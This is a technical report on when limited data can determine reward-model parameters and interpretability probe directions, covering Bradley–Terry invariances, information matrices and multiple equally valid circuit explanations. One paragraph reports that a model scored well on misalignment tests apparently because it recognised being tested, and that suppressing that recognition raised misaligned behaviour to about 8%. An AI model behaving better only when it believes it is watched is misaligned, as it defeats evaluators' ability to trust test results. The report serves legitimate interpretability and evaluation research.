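# Identifiability of reward models and interpretability probes from limited data

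## What it means for data to determine a parameter

Identifiability depends on both the statistical model and the kind of data. A model is identifiable if different values of its parameters would produce different data, so that enough observations could single out the true value. If two values would produce exactly the same data, no analysis of those data can determine which is true. The question arises whenever someone interprets the parameters of a fitted model.

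Researchers in artificial intelligence infer parameters from data for two kinds of learned object. A reward model is a function that scores the outputs or actions of an AI system, and developers use it to train language models to produce outputs that people prefer. An interpretability probe is a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a statement is false, from the internal activations of a neural network. A probe can have thousands of parameters and a reward model billions, but the human judgements and labelled examples used to train them cost money to collect and are limited in number.

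### Reward models and probes

Most reward models for text start life as language models. *ToolRM* (2025) describes the usual construction: take a fine-tuned language model and put a linear layer in place of its last layer, so that the network returns a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The training data are pairs of responses in which a person, or another model, preferred $y_+$ to $y_-$. To connect scores with preferences, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of their reward difference:

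$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then fits $r$ by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-))$ over the pairs, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. The formula depends only on these differences, and Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that in general no unique reward function maximises this likelihood. Analysts can also infer a reward from behaviour by looking for the function under which the observed choices were likely.

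A linear probe is a much smaller thing. The analyst runs a language model on labelled texts, records the activation vector $h(x)$ at some layer, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. The probe computes a score $s(x) = w^\top h(x) + b$, and the analyst picks the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise the logistic loss

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i s(x_i)}\big), \qquad y_i \in \{-1, +1\}.$$

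*Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes as detectors of sabotage and deception, fits a separate linear probe of this form at each of six layers, using activations rescaled to a standard size. Many researchers add a regulariser, a penalty that favours some solutions over others. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) adds the squared length of $w$ to the loss. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) adds the same type of penalty to a linear regression, whose weights can be computed in closed form.

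People use probes to find directions in activation space as well as to make predictions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) scales the weight vector of a logistic probe to length one and projects activations onto this probe direction. The network may not encode the property along that direction. The direction is identifiable only if the labelled examples single it out, and good accuracy does not show that they do.

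### The definition and where it comes from

A model's parameters $\theta$ imply a probability distribution $P_\theta$ for the data. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as identifiable when the map from $\theta$ to $P_\theta$ is one-to-one. If $\theta_1 \neq \theta_2$ but $P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2}$, the data cannot distinguish the two values. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) call such values observationally equivalent in their economics dictionary entry *identification*. All the values that a given kind of data cannot tell apart form an equivalence class, and a model is identifiable when every class has a single member.

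Dufour and Hsiao give a very simple example. Suppose a measurement follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_1 - \mu_2$. With enough measurements, an analyst can learn that the difference is 2, but never whether the pair is (3, 1) or (10, 8). An outside assumption such as $\mu_2 = 3\mu_1$ yields a unique answer, (−1, −3), but the measurements give no reason to prefer that pair to others with the same difference. Some functions of the parameters may still be identifiable. A function is identifiable if it takes the same value throughout the equivalence class, as the difference of the means and the variance of the measurement do here. A second instrument that measured $\mu_1$ alone would make all the parameters identifiable, so calling a parameter "not identifiable" means little without specifying the data.

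Economists were the first to encounter the problem of identifiability. Dufour and Hsiao trace it to Wright and Working, writing between 1915 and 1928, and much of the later work concerned systems of simultaneous equations. Multiplying such a system by any invertible matrix gives a different system that implies the same observable data, so an economist needs outside restrictions to know which system produced the data. In control theory, Bellman and Åström (1970), in *On Structural Identifiability*, asked how far input and output measurements can reveal a system's internal structure, and which experiments would determine its internal couplings. Systems biologists took up the idea because they fit differential equations with dozens of unknown rate constants to a modest number of noisy measurements. Interpretability researchers took it up much later. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*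 (2025) argues that explanations of neural networks, including probes, are parameters that analysts infer from data, and that claims about them need an identifiability analysis, just as claims about other parameters do.

### In principle and in practice

Structural identifiability concerns whether unlimited, noise-free data of a given kind would determine a parameter uniquely. A parameter is globally identifiable if no other value would give the same output, and locally identifiable if no other value in some neighbourhood of the true one would. According to *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026), a finite set of possible values remains when a parameter is only locally identifiable, and a continuum remains when it is not even that.

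Practical identifiability concerns whether the finite, noisy data at hand determine a parameter, and researchers disagree somewhat about how to define it. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, require the confidence interval of every estimated parameter to be finite. Heinrich, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2025), in a review also called *On structural and practical identifiability*, keep that definition but report the objection that it depends on an arbitrary choice of confidence level, and that other researchers prefer to speak of degrees of identifiability. Preston and colleagues ask whether the uncertainty is acceptably low. Their version suits probes and reward models better, since a finite interval can still be too wide to be useful. For example, an analyst learns almost nothing from knowing that a weight lies between −50 and 50. This report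 therefore calls a parameter practically identifiable if the data determine it precisely enough for its use.

Structural identifiability is necessary for practical identifiability. If two values imply the same distribution of data, no finite sample from that distribution can distinguish them, and any honest confidence region that contains one contains the other. Structural identifiability is not sufficient, because noise and small samples can hide the difference between values that ideal data would distinguish. For example, the model of cancer treatment with the drug Taxol in *Confidence intervals by constrained optimization* (Borisov and Metelkin, 2020) is structurally identifiable, but the available measurements are insufficient to recover all five of its unknown parameters.

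More measurements of the same kind will shrink the uncertainty if the problem is practical. As Alsammani stresses, they will not help if it is structural, so the analyst has to measure something different or change the model.

### The linear model

All of this becomes concrete in the model

$$y = X\theta + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ holds $n$ measurements, $\theta$ holds $p$ unknown parameters and $\varepsilon$ is independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The matrix $X$ has one row per measurement, and statisticians call it the design matrix because it records which measurements somebody chose to make. For a probe fitted by linear regression, each row is the activation vector of one labelled text.

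Least squares gives the estimate $\hat\theta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, provided the inverse exists. Over repeated samples the estimate varies around the true value with covariance $\mathcal{I}^{-1}$, where

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X$$

is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how much the data reveal about each direction in parameter space. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the variance of the estimate is $1/\lambda$. The confidence region is therefore an ellipse (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions) whose axes lie along the eigenvectors, with lengths proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. A large eigenvalue means a short axis and a well-determined direction. An eigenvalue of zero means an axis of infinite length, and the data contain nothing at all about movement along it.

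For example, suppose a probe predicts a numerical rating from two activation coordinates, with noise variance one. Across 100 texts, each coordinate has mean zero and mean square one, and the correlation between them is 0.98. Then $\mathcal{I}$ has 100 on its diagonal and 98 off it. Its eigenvalues are 198, for the direction in which both weights rise together, and 2, for the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The ellipse is about ten times as long as it is wide, and it lies at 45 degrees to both axes.

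Suppose the fit returns a weight of 0.5 on each coordinate. The standard error of each weight is about 0.5, so each 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 1.5, and the analyst cannot conclude that the first coordinate matters. The sum of the two weights has a standard error of 0.1 and an interval from 0.8 to 1.2, because the errors in the two weights nearly cancel when added. The data therefore determine the sum well but each weight poorly. In general, the variance of a combination $a^\top\hat\theta$ is $a^\top\mathcal{I}^{-1}a$, which is small when $a$ points along the eigenvectors of $\mathcal{I}$ with large eigenvalues.

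More texts help, up to a point that depends on the correlation:

| Labelled texts | Correlation of the coordinates | Standard error of each weight | Standard error of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | no finite value | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | no finite value | 0.01 |

With a correlation of 0.98, the weights are structurally identifiable, and a hundred times as many texts makes the estimates ten times as precise. With a correlation of exactly one, the smaller eigenvalue is zero at every sample size, but the sum of the weights can still be estimated. Dufour and Hsiao show that a combination $c^\top\theta$ is identifiable if and only if $c = X^\top X d$ for some vector $d$. The sum, $c = (1, 1)$, meets this condition here, but the first weight alone, $c = (1, 0)$, does not.

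A zero eigenvalue can also arise from too little data. Preston and colleagues point out that one always appears when there are fewer data points than parameters. A probe on 4,096 activation coordinates with 500 labelled texts has at least 3,596 directions about which its data contain no information. More texts would constrain some of those directions, but might not constrain others if the network never varies its activations along them on texts of that kind. A single data set of this size cannot show which directions are which.

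Software can return a unique answer even when the data do not determine the weights. The closed-form fit in *Model Internal Sleuthing* replaces $X^\top X$ with $X^\top X + \lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is now the penalty strength, and this matrix is invertible for any data. In the example with perfectly correlated coordinates, a fit with a light penalty returns almost equal weights every time. The answer is unique because the penalty is larger for longer weight vectors, but an analyst who sees one stable answer could easily mistake it for a finding about the network.

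### Curved models, redundant parameters and swaps

Reward models and logistic probes are nonlinear because a logistic function converts their scores into label probabilities. The same analysis applies if we replace $X$ with the matrix of derivatives of the expected data with respect to the parameters and, for binary labels, weight each observation by an amount that depends on its probability. The information therefore depends on the parameter values. Preston and colleagues illustrate this with $f(\theta) = 1 + 1/\theta$. Observing $f$ determines $\theta$ precisely when $\theta$ is small, but when $\theta$ is large, even big changes in it barely affect $f$.

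Under the Bradley–Terry model, one preference label carries information $p(1-p)$ about the reward difference between two responses, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that this information peaks near an even split. It is 0.25 when the reward difference is zero, but only about 0.0025 when the difference is 6 and the better response wins 99.75% of the time. At that difference, an analyst needs roughly a hundred times as many labels for the same precision. Relatively few comparisons can establish that one response is much better than another, but estimating how much better takes many more.

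Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, proved that under weak regularity conditions a parameter vector is locally identifiable exactly when the information matrix is nonsingular, meaning it has no zero eigenvalue. This equivalence can fail without those conditions. For example, if the expected observation is $\theta^3$, the information is zero at $\theta = 0$ even though the map is one-to-one. For most purposes, though, a zero eigenvalue is a reliable sign that the parameter vector is not locally identifiable.

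The most common cause of such a zero is a redundant parameter. Preston and colleagues give the example of the curve $\theta_1\exp(\theta_2 x + \theta_3)$, which equals $\theta_1 e^{\theta_3}\exp(\theta_2 x)$. Doubling $\theta_1$ and subtracting $\log 2$ from $\theta_3$ leaves the curve unchanged, so data can determine only $\theta_2$ and the product $\theta_1 e^{\theta_3}$. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example from preference data. A person compares two answers whose true reward gap is $\Delta$, with only partial attention $\beta$ and a default leaning $\eta$ towards one of them, so the log-odds of the choice are $\eta + \beta\Delta$. Repeated labels for that pair determine only this sum, so the information matrix for the three unknowns has rank one. A small gap between answers that the labeller read closely can produce the same log-odds as a large gap between answers that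 the labeller skimmed.

Other ambiguities can remain even when the information matrix is nonsingular. The curve $e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}$ does not change if $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are swapped. With decay rates of 1 and 3, the matrix is nonsingular and nearby values all give different curves, so the model is locally identifiable. But (3, 1) fits exactly as well as (1, 3), so the model is not globally identifiable until the analyst imposes an order such as $\theta_1 > \theta_2$. This ambiguity is often harmless because the names of the two rates were arbitrary, but it causes problems when someone compares parameters across separate fits. *Telling FIBS* also trains nonlinear probes with a hidden layer of 256 units. Reordering those units does not change any prediction, so hidden unit 17 in one fit need not correspond to hidden unit 17 in the next.

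The ellipse is also only an approximation when the model is nonlinear. Wieland and colleagues show that intervals from the Fisher information matrix can be too wide or too narrow, and can be finite when the true interval is infinite. They prefer the profile likelihood, which gives the best fit attainable at each fixed value of one parameter.

### Sloppiness

A model is sloppy when the eigenvalues of its information matrix are spread roughly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over many orders of magnitude. The data then determine a few combinations of parameters tightly and leave others very loose. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, found this pattern in all 17 biological models they examined. Their main example was a cell-signalling model with 48 parameters, which earlier researchers had fitted to 68 data points.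 The 95% interval for each parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model gave tight predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, checked six sloppy models and found all of them at least locally structurally identifiable, although some readers took sloppiness to mean that nobody can estimate the parameters of such models. The size of an eigenvalue also depends on the choice of variables. *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) points out that a suitable change of variables can turn the eigenvalues into any positive numbers. A smooth, invertible change of variables cannot remove a zero eigenvalue, though, which is one reason to distinguish zero eigenvalues from very small ones.

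### Why a good fit says nothing about uniqueness

The likelihood measures how well a parameter value accounts for the data. All members of an equivalence class imply the same distribution of data and so have the same likelihood. The maximum value of the likelihood therefore doesn't indicate how many parameter values attain it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, from misspecification, where even the best admissible explanation fits badly. A good fit is evidence against misspecification but doesn't indicate whether the parameter is identifiable. A more flexible model tends to improve the fit while enlarging the set of parameter values that achieve it.

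An agent's behaviour can provide far too little data to determine its rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the unknowns when an analyst tries to recover an agent's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about the world from its choices. With 10 possible states and 3 actions, its formula gives 321 unknowns, but a complete record of the agent's choice probabilities supplies only 20 numbers. An analyst who supplies the missing information with a wrong assumption can match the behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the rewards and about what the agent would do in other circumstances.

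Testing on held-out data from the same source as the training data does not help determine the parameter. If the two perfectly correlated coordinates in the earlier probe example are always equal, weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give identical scores on every training text and every held-out text from that source, so they have the same accuracy. But on an input whose first coordinate is 1 and whose second is −1, the three scores are 1, −1 and 0.

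## Deciding which quantity the data must determine

In the example of the probe with two equal coordinates, an analyst who only wants to label more texts of the same kind can use any of the three sets of weights. An analyst who wants to know which coordinate the network relies on has learned nothing. Whether the data are sufficient therefore depends on the quantity of interest, meaning what the analyst wants to know. It is worth settling that before collecting anything, because the usual candidates differ a lot in how much ambiguity they can absorb:

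| Quantity of interest | Example of a use | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model: the weights | Editing the model's internals | None |
| Reward model: score differences between responses to a prompt | Training a language model on the scores | Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt |
| Reward model: the ranking of responses to a prompt | Picking the best of several responses | Any increasing transformation of the scores |
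| Reward model: the optimal policy | Training an agent for the environment the data came from | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal there |
| Reward model: the optimal policy in a changed environment | Deploying an agent somewhere new | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the new environment |
| Probe: the label | Classifying more texts from the same source | Any change that keeps the sign of the score on those texts |
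| Probe: the direction | Comparing two concepts in activation space | Rescaling the weights by a positive number, or changing the offset |
| Probe: the claim that the network uses the direction | Explaining the network's behaviour | Not a function of the probe's weights |

Developers rarely need to know a reward model's weights. To pick the best of several responses, they only need to know how the model ranks them. But a training method that trades off a high chance of a good response against a small chance of an excellent one also needs the sizes of the differences in reward.

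The claim that the network uses a direction differs in kind from the other entries in the table, because labelled activations record what the network computed at one layer, not whether later layers use it. Even if the data determined the direction perfectly, testing this claim would require changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

### When ambiguity does no harm

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test for whether data suffice for a use. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce, in unlimited quantity. They treat a use as a function $g$ that takes a reward function and returns the answer the developer wants, such as the optimal policy (the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward).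 Each function partitions the reward functions into classes. Two reward functions share a class under $f$ if they would produce the same data, and they share a class under $g$ if they would give the same answer. The data suffice for the use when

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

Every class of $f$ then lies inside a single class of $g$, so it doesn't matter which fitting reward function a training run finds.

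A small invented example can both pass and fail this test. An agent chooses once between a safe action, which always leads to outcome A, and a gamble, which leads to B or C with equal probability. Two reward functions agree about A and B but not about C:

| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Expected reward of the gamble | Best action | Chance of preferring C to A under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
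| First reward function | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Safe | 62% |
| Second reward function | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | Gamble | 88% |

Suppose a labeller compares pairs of outcomes and always prefers the one with the higher reward. Both reward functions rank C above A and A above B, so they produce the same labels however many the developer collects, but the best action differs between them. The test fails because the choice between the actions depends on how much better C is than A, and the labels give only the order.

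Now suppose the labeller makes mistakes at the rate that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. With enough labels, the developer can tell a 62% win rate from an 88% one, and can work out the reward difference between any two outcomes from how often each one wins. The expected reward of an action is an average over outcomes, so these differences determine which action is better. Adding 10 to all three rewards would change neither the labels nor the best action, so the test passes.

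Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions. Comparisons with this kind of noise leave open the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. Potential shaping changes the reward by adding the discounted potential of the next state and subtracting the potential of the current one. The comparisons leave this change open only when it shifts the total reward of every trajectory by the same amount, which does not affect which policy is optimal. Noiseless comparisons are not enough to determine the optimal policy in some environments where outcomes depend on chance.

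Surprisingly, a fallible labeller is more informative than an infallible one, but this result is fragile. If the labeller got 10% of pairs wrong regardless of the gap in reward, C would beat A 90% of the time under both reward functions and the test would fail again. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. Passing the test therefore shows only that the quantity of interest is structurally identifiable under that model. Failing it is more conclusive, because more data of the same kind can't fix the problem.

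Data that suffice in one environment can be insufficient in another. In the example, the noisy comparisons would still suffice if B became more likely than C, because they determine all the reward differences. They would not suffice if the gamble could now lead to a new outcome D that no labeller saw. Many kinds of behavioural data reveal at best the average reward of each action, and such data can become insufficient when only the probabilities change. They cannot distinguish rewards of 0 for B and 1.5 for C from the reverse. If the chance of B rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 0.15 in the first case and 1.35 in the second, while the safe action is still worth 1.

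How much demonstrations narrow down the reward function also depends on the environment where they are collected. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same reward features but different layouts. Optimal demonstrations in one rule out every reward function that optimal demonstrations in the other rule out, plus some that the other leaves possible. A full description of the data source therefore has to include the demonstrator's environment as well as the fact that the demonstrations are optimal.

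The test gives only a yes or a no, but a developer may accept a reward function that is slightly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore adds a measure of size, the diameter of a class, which is the largest distance between any two of its reward functions under a chosen distance. If that distance reflects how much reward an agent would lose by optimising the wrong function, a small diameter means that the remaining ambiguity can cause little loss of reward. The diameter is only a summary, so two data sources with the same diameter can still leave different features of the reward function undetermined.

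The test also applies to probes, with weight vectors in place of reward functions. The three weightings at the start of this section pass it when the goal is to label similar texts, but fail it when the goal is to find a direction.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

In interpretability, the quantity of interest is often an explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding an algorithm inside it. They typically look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections, and then interpret what each part computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many such explanations pass the field's own tests, using networks small enough to list every candidate.

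Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, the Boolean function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and kept the 85 that made no errors. For each circuit, they listed every way of interpreting its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

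They then worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. They took two formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could act as each formula's intermediate gates. They tested each match by setting a gate to some value and the matching neurons to the corresponding activations. A match passed if the formula and the network gave the same output every time. They found 159 matches that passed, with some for each formula, so by this test the same network implements two different algorithms.

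As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between algorithm and neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

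The figure of 910,000 explanations overstates the number of different ideas about how the network works, because a circuit with one superfluous connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. On the other hand, the larger experiments left out the densest circuits because there were too many to check. The finding that two different formulas both pass perfectly doesn't depend on how the circuits are counted.

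Choosing the smallest circuit may not give a unique answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy a binary input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A and one containing only B both reproduce the network's behaviour, and they are equally small. Data from interventions on the nodes can rule both out. If an experimenter forces B to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit without B still outputs 0. Forcing A to 1 rules out the other small circuit in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes.

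Méloux and colleagues concede that toy networks might be unusual, but they also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect the same in other networks. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of a network that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same output. The small difference in output doesn't change the network's decision if the decision's margin is larger than that difference.

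Some evidence now comes from pretrained language models as well. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions that require an intermediate step. For example, answering one question about *The Lion King* with Scar requires first identifying the main character, Simba. Copying the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, usually made the model prefer Simba to Scar. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, 3 of 10 in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third had two subsets with no neurons in common that could each change it. Yavuz identified these pairs from the models' scores for the two answers and did not check them by generating text.

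### Whether an explanation must be unique

Some researchers don't consider this a problem. They take the pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues describe without fully endorsing, that an explanation only needs to predict what the network will do and let people control it. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which are based on different underlying quantities but give the same predictions.

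An earlier dispute concerned the same point. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some interventions on activations create an "interpretability illusion" because they can work through normally dormant pathways. Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under that definition. Méloux and colleagues read the reply as partly pragmatic, defending the explanations as useful because they still predicted and controlled behaviour.

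In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives up on complete reverse-engineering and instead judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen because success would indicate progress towards a real goal. Its leading example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, apparently because it often recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector linked to this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. For this purpose, they did not need to show that no other vector would work.

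Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out rival explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. This amounts to requiring identifiability. Both sides cite disappointing results from probes built on sparse autoencoders (networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features). The DeepMind team had expected these probes to generalise better to shifted data, but they mostly did not. The team took this as a reason to test on proxy tasks early, while Joshi and colleagues take it to show that the training data never determined which features should generalise.

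The case for uniqueness is strongest when someone else has to rely on the explanation. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, imagines a company that files a circuit-based account of its AI system under the EU's AI Act, and asks whether a second competent analyst would file the same account. Mahale ran circuit discovery on the small language model GPT-2 with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and converted each circuit into a standard statement about where the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Among the combinations that yielded a statement, 73% of pairs disagreed. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers and the next most common to late layers. The 73% figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the settings produced circuits of very different sizes. But when Mahale dropped size from the statement and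 compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The study covers one model and one task.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also found multiple circuits, but the differences between them mattered much less. The study extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a copying task, varying how common the input tokens were. The circuits looked different, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for rare tokens, for example, also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The paper concludes that circuit discovery samples from an equivalence class of interchangeable circuits. Mahale's circuits, by contrast, were functionally almost uncorrelated. One likely reason is that Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method fixed, while Mahale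 varied it.

Some disagreement between interpretations of the same circuit is also unavoidable and harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that interpretations depend on a chosen level of abstraction, so changing the level changes the interpretation. Two descriptions at different levels can both be right. Méloux and colleagues avoided this complication by fixing what they were explaining and how they simplified it, so their rival explanations do conflict.

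The test that Skalse and colleagues devised for rewards settles much of this dispute. An explanation need not be unique if all the explanations that fit would give the same answer in the intended use. By this test, the circuits of Makou and colleagues seem adequate for predicting copying behaviour, but Mahale's are inadequate for telling a regulator which layers are responsible. The pragmatists are right that most uses do not require uniqueness. But a proxy task tests agreement only under its own conditions, so using the explanation elsewhere requires some reason to think that the other explanations that fit would give the same answer there too.

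### Stating what a claim is about

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state the estimand, the class of interventions and the equivalence class for every interpretability claim. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The class of interventions is the set of manipulations of the network that the claim covers. The equivalence class here consists of hypotheses about the network instead of parameter values.

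They illustrate the proposal with refusals. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, the estimand is a correlation, and the evidence supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer. It does not show that the layer causes refusals, since an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the refusals. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the analyst has learned the effect of that replacement on the prompts tested, but not whether other mechanisms exist or whether this one would operate on new attacks. To say that a particular harmful answer would have been a refusal under different activations, the analyst also needs a model of what stays fixed while the activations change.

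The type of intervention can determine whether a group of neurons matters. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capital cities, and its preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly constant across questions. The model depended on that constant signal. The claim that these neurons matter therefore holds for zeroing but not for this replacement, and neither experiment gives any reason to think that they store facts about particular capitals.

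How small the equivalence class must be depends on the task. For a binary classifier, Joshi and colleagues think it is enough to recover the network's internal variables up to an affine transformation (an invertible linear map plus a shift), because a linear decision boundary stays linear under such a transformation. To steer a model, the analyst must also separate the block of variables that belongs to a concept from the other blocks, but need not separate the variables within it. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires recovering each variable separately. They present these as minimum requirements and leave it to future experiments to establish how large the class can be in practice.

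Researchers don't usually write this way. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They inferred the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely, so the figure is a better measure of ambiguous wording than of false conclusions.

For a deception probe with no supporting intervention experiments, the estimand might be the label on transcripts like those in the training set. The class of interventions would be empty, and the equivalence class would contain every weight vector that gives the same labels on such transcripts. A claim of this form supports using the probe on more transcripts of the same kind, but not calling its weight vector the network's deception direction.

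## Reward models trained on comparisons: what the comparisons leave open

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, most of what comparisons leave open about a reward function follows from its formula.

### A free constant for every prompt

Take any reward function $r$ and add an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. For any two responses to that prompt, the new function $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$ gives

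$$r'(x,y_+) - r'(x,y_-) = r(x,y_+) + c(x) - r(x,y_-) - c(x) = r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-).$$

Comparisons normally pair two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to that prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the likelihood. The data therefore leave one constant undetermined for each prompt, however many labels the developer collects.

Suppose a reward model gives 4.1 to an answer about tax and 1.3 to a poem. The model would fit the comparison labels equally well if it scored every response to the tax question ten points lower, so these scores are no evidence that the tax answer is better than the poem. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends evaluating reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and effect on downstream behaviour, and not treating a raw score as an absolute utility.

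The constant usually does no harm in training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard objective, which favours high scores and penalises departures from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with strength $\tau$. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\tau}}.$$

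Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and denominator of the policy by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change. But it can change the result when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every prompt whose best answer scores below 2, or by comparing one model's average score on coding questions with another's on medical ones. Comparing averages over the same prompts is safe, because the constants cancel.

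Zeng and colleagues note that the reward becomes unique if the analyst already knows the reward of one reference action. For a language model, that means one reference response per prompt. Setting all those reference scores to zero is a convention, though, and makes scores comparable across prompts only if the reference responses really are equally good. (Anchors can also reduce the variance of rewards, which a later section covers.)

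### Which responses the comparisons connect

Within a prompt, the data may leave more than one constant undetermined. The number depends on the comparison graph, which has a point for each response and a line between any two that somebody compared. If the graph is connected, the labels determine the difference in reward between any two responses, because it equals the sum of the differences along a path between them, and only one shared constant remains undetermined.

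Suppose labellers compared four responses only as A–B and C–D. A beat B 73% of the time, a score difference of 1, and C beat D 88% of the time, a score difference of 2. Scores of 1, 0, 2 and 0 for the four responses fit these rates and make C the best. Scores of 11, 10, 2 and 0 fit equally well and make A the best. The information matrix has two zero eigenvalues, one for raising A and B together and one for raising C and D together. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) observe in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data can rank two items from groups that nobody compared with each other. Labels on one pair across the groups, such as B–C, would solve the problem.

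The precision of an estimated reward difference also depends on how comparisons link the two responses. If responses form a chain A–B–C–D with 100 nearly even comparisons on each link, the estimated difference between neighbours has a standard error of 0.2. Errors accumulate along the chain, so the standard error for A and D is 0.35. Another 100 comparisons directly between A and D would halve it. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison adds conductance. Their bound on the error for a pair has one term that grows with the resistance between the two items and another that depends on how well connected the whole graph is.

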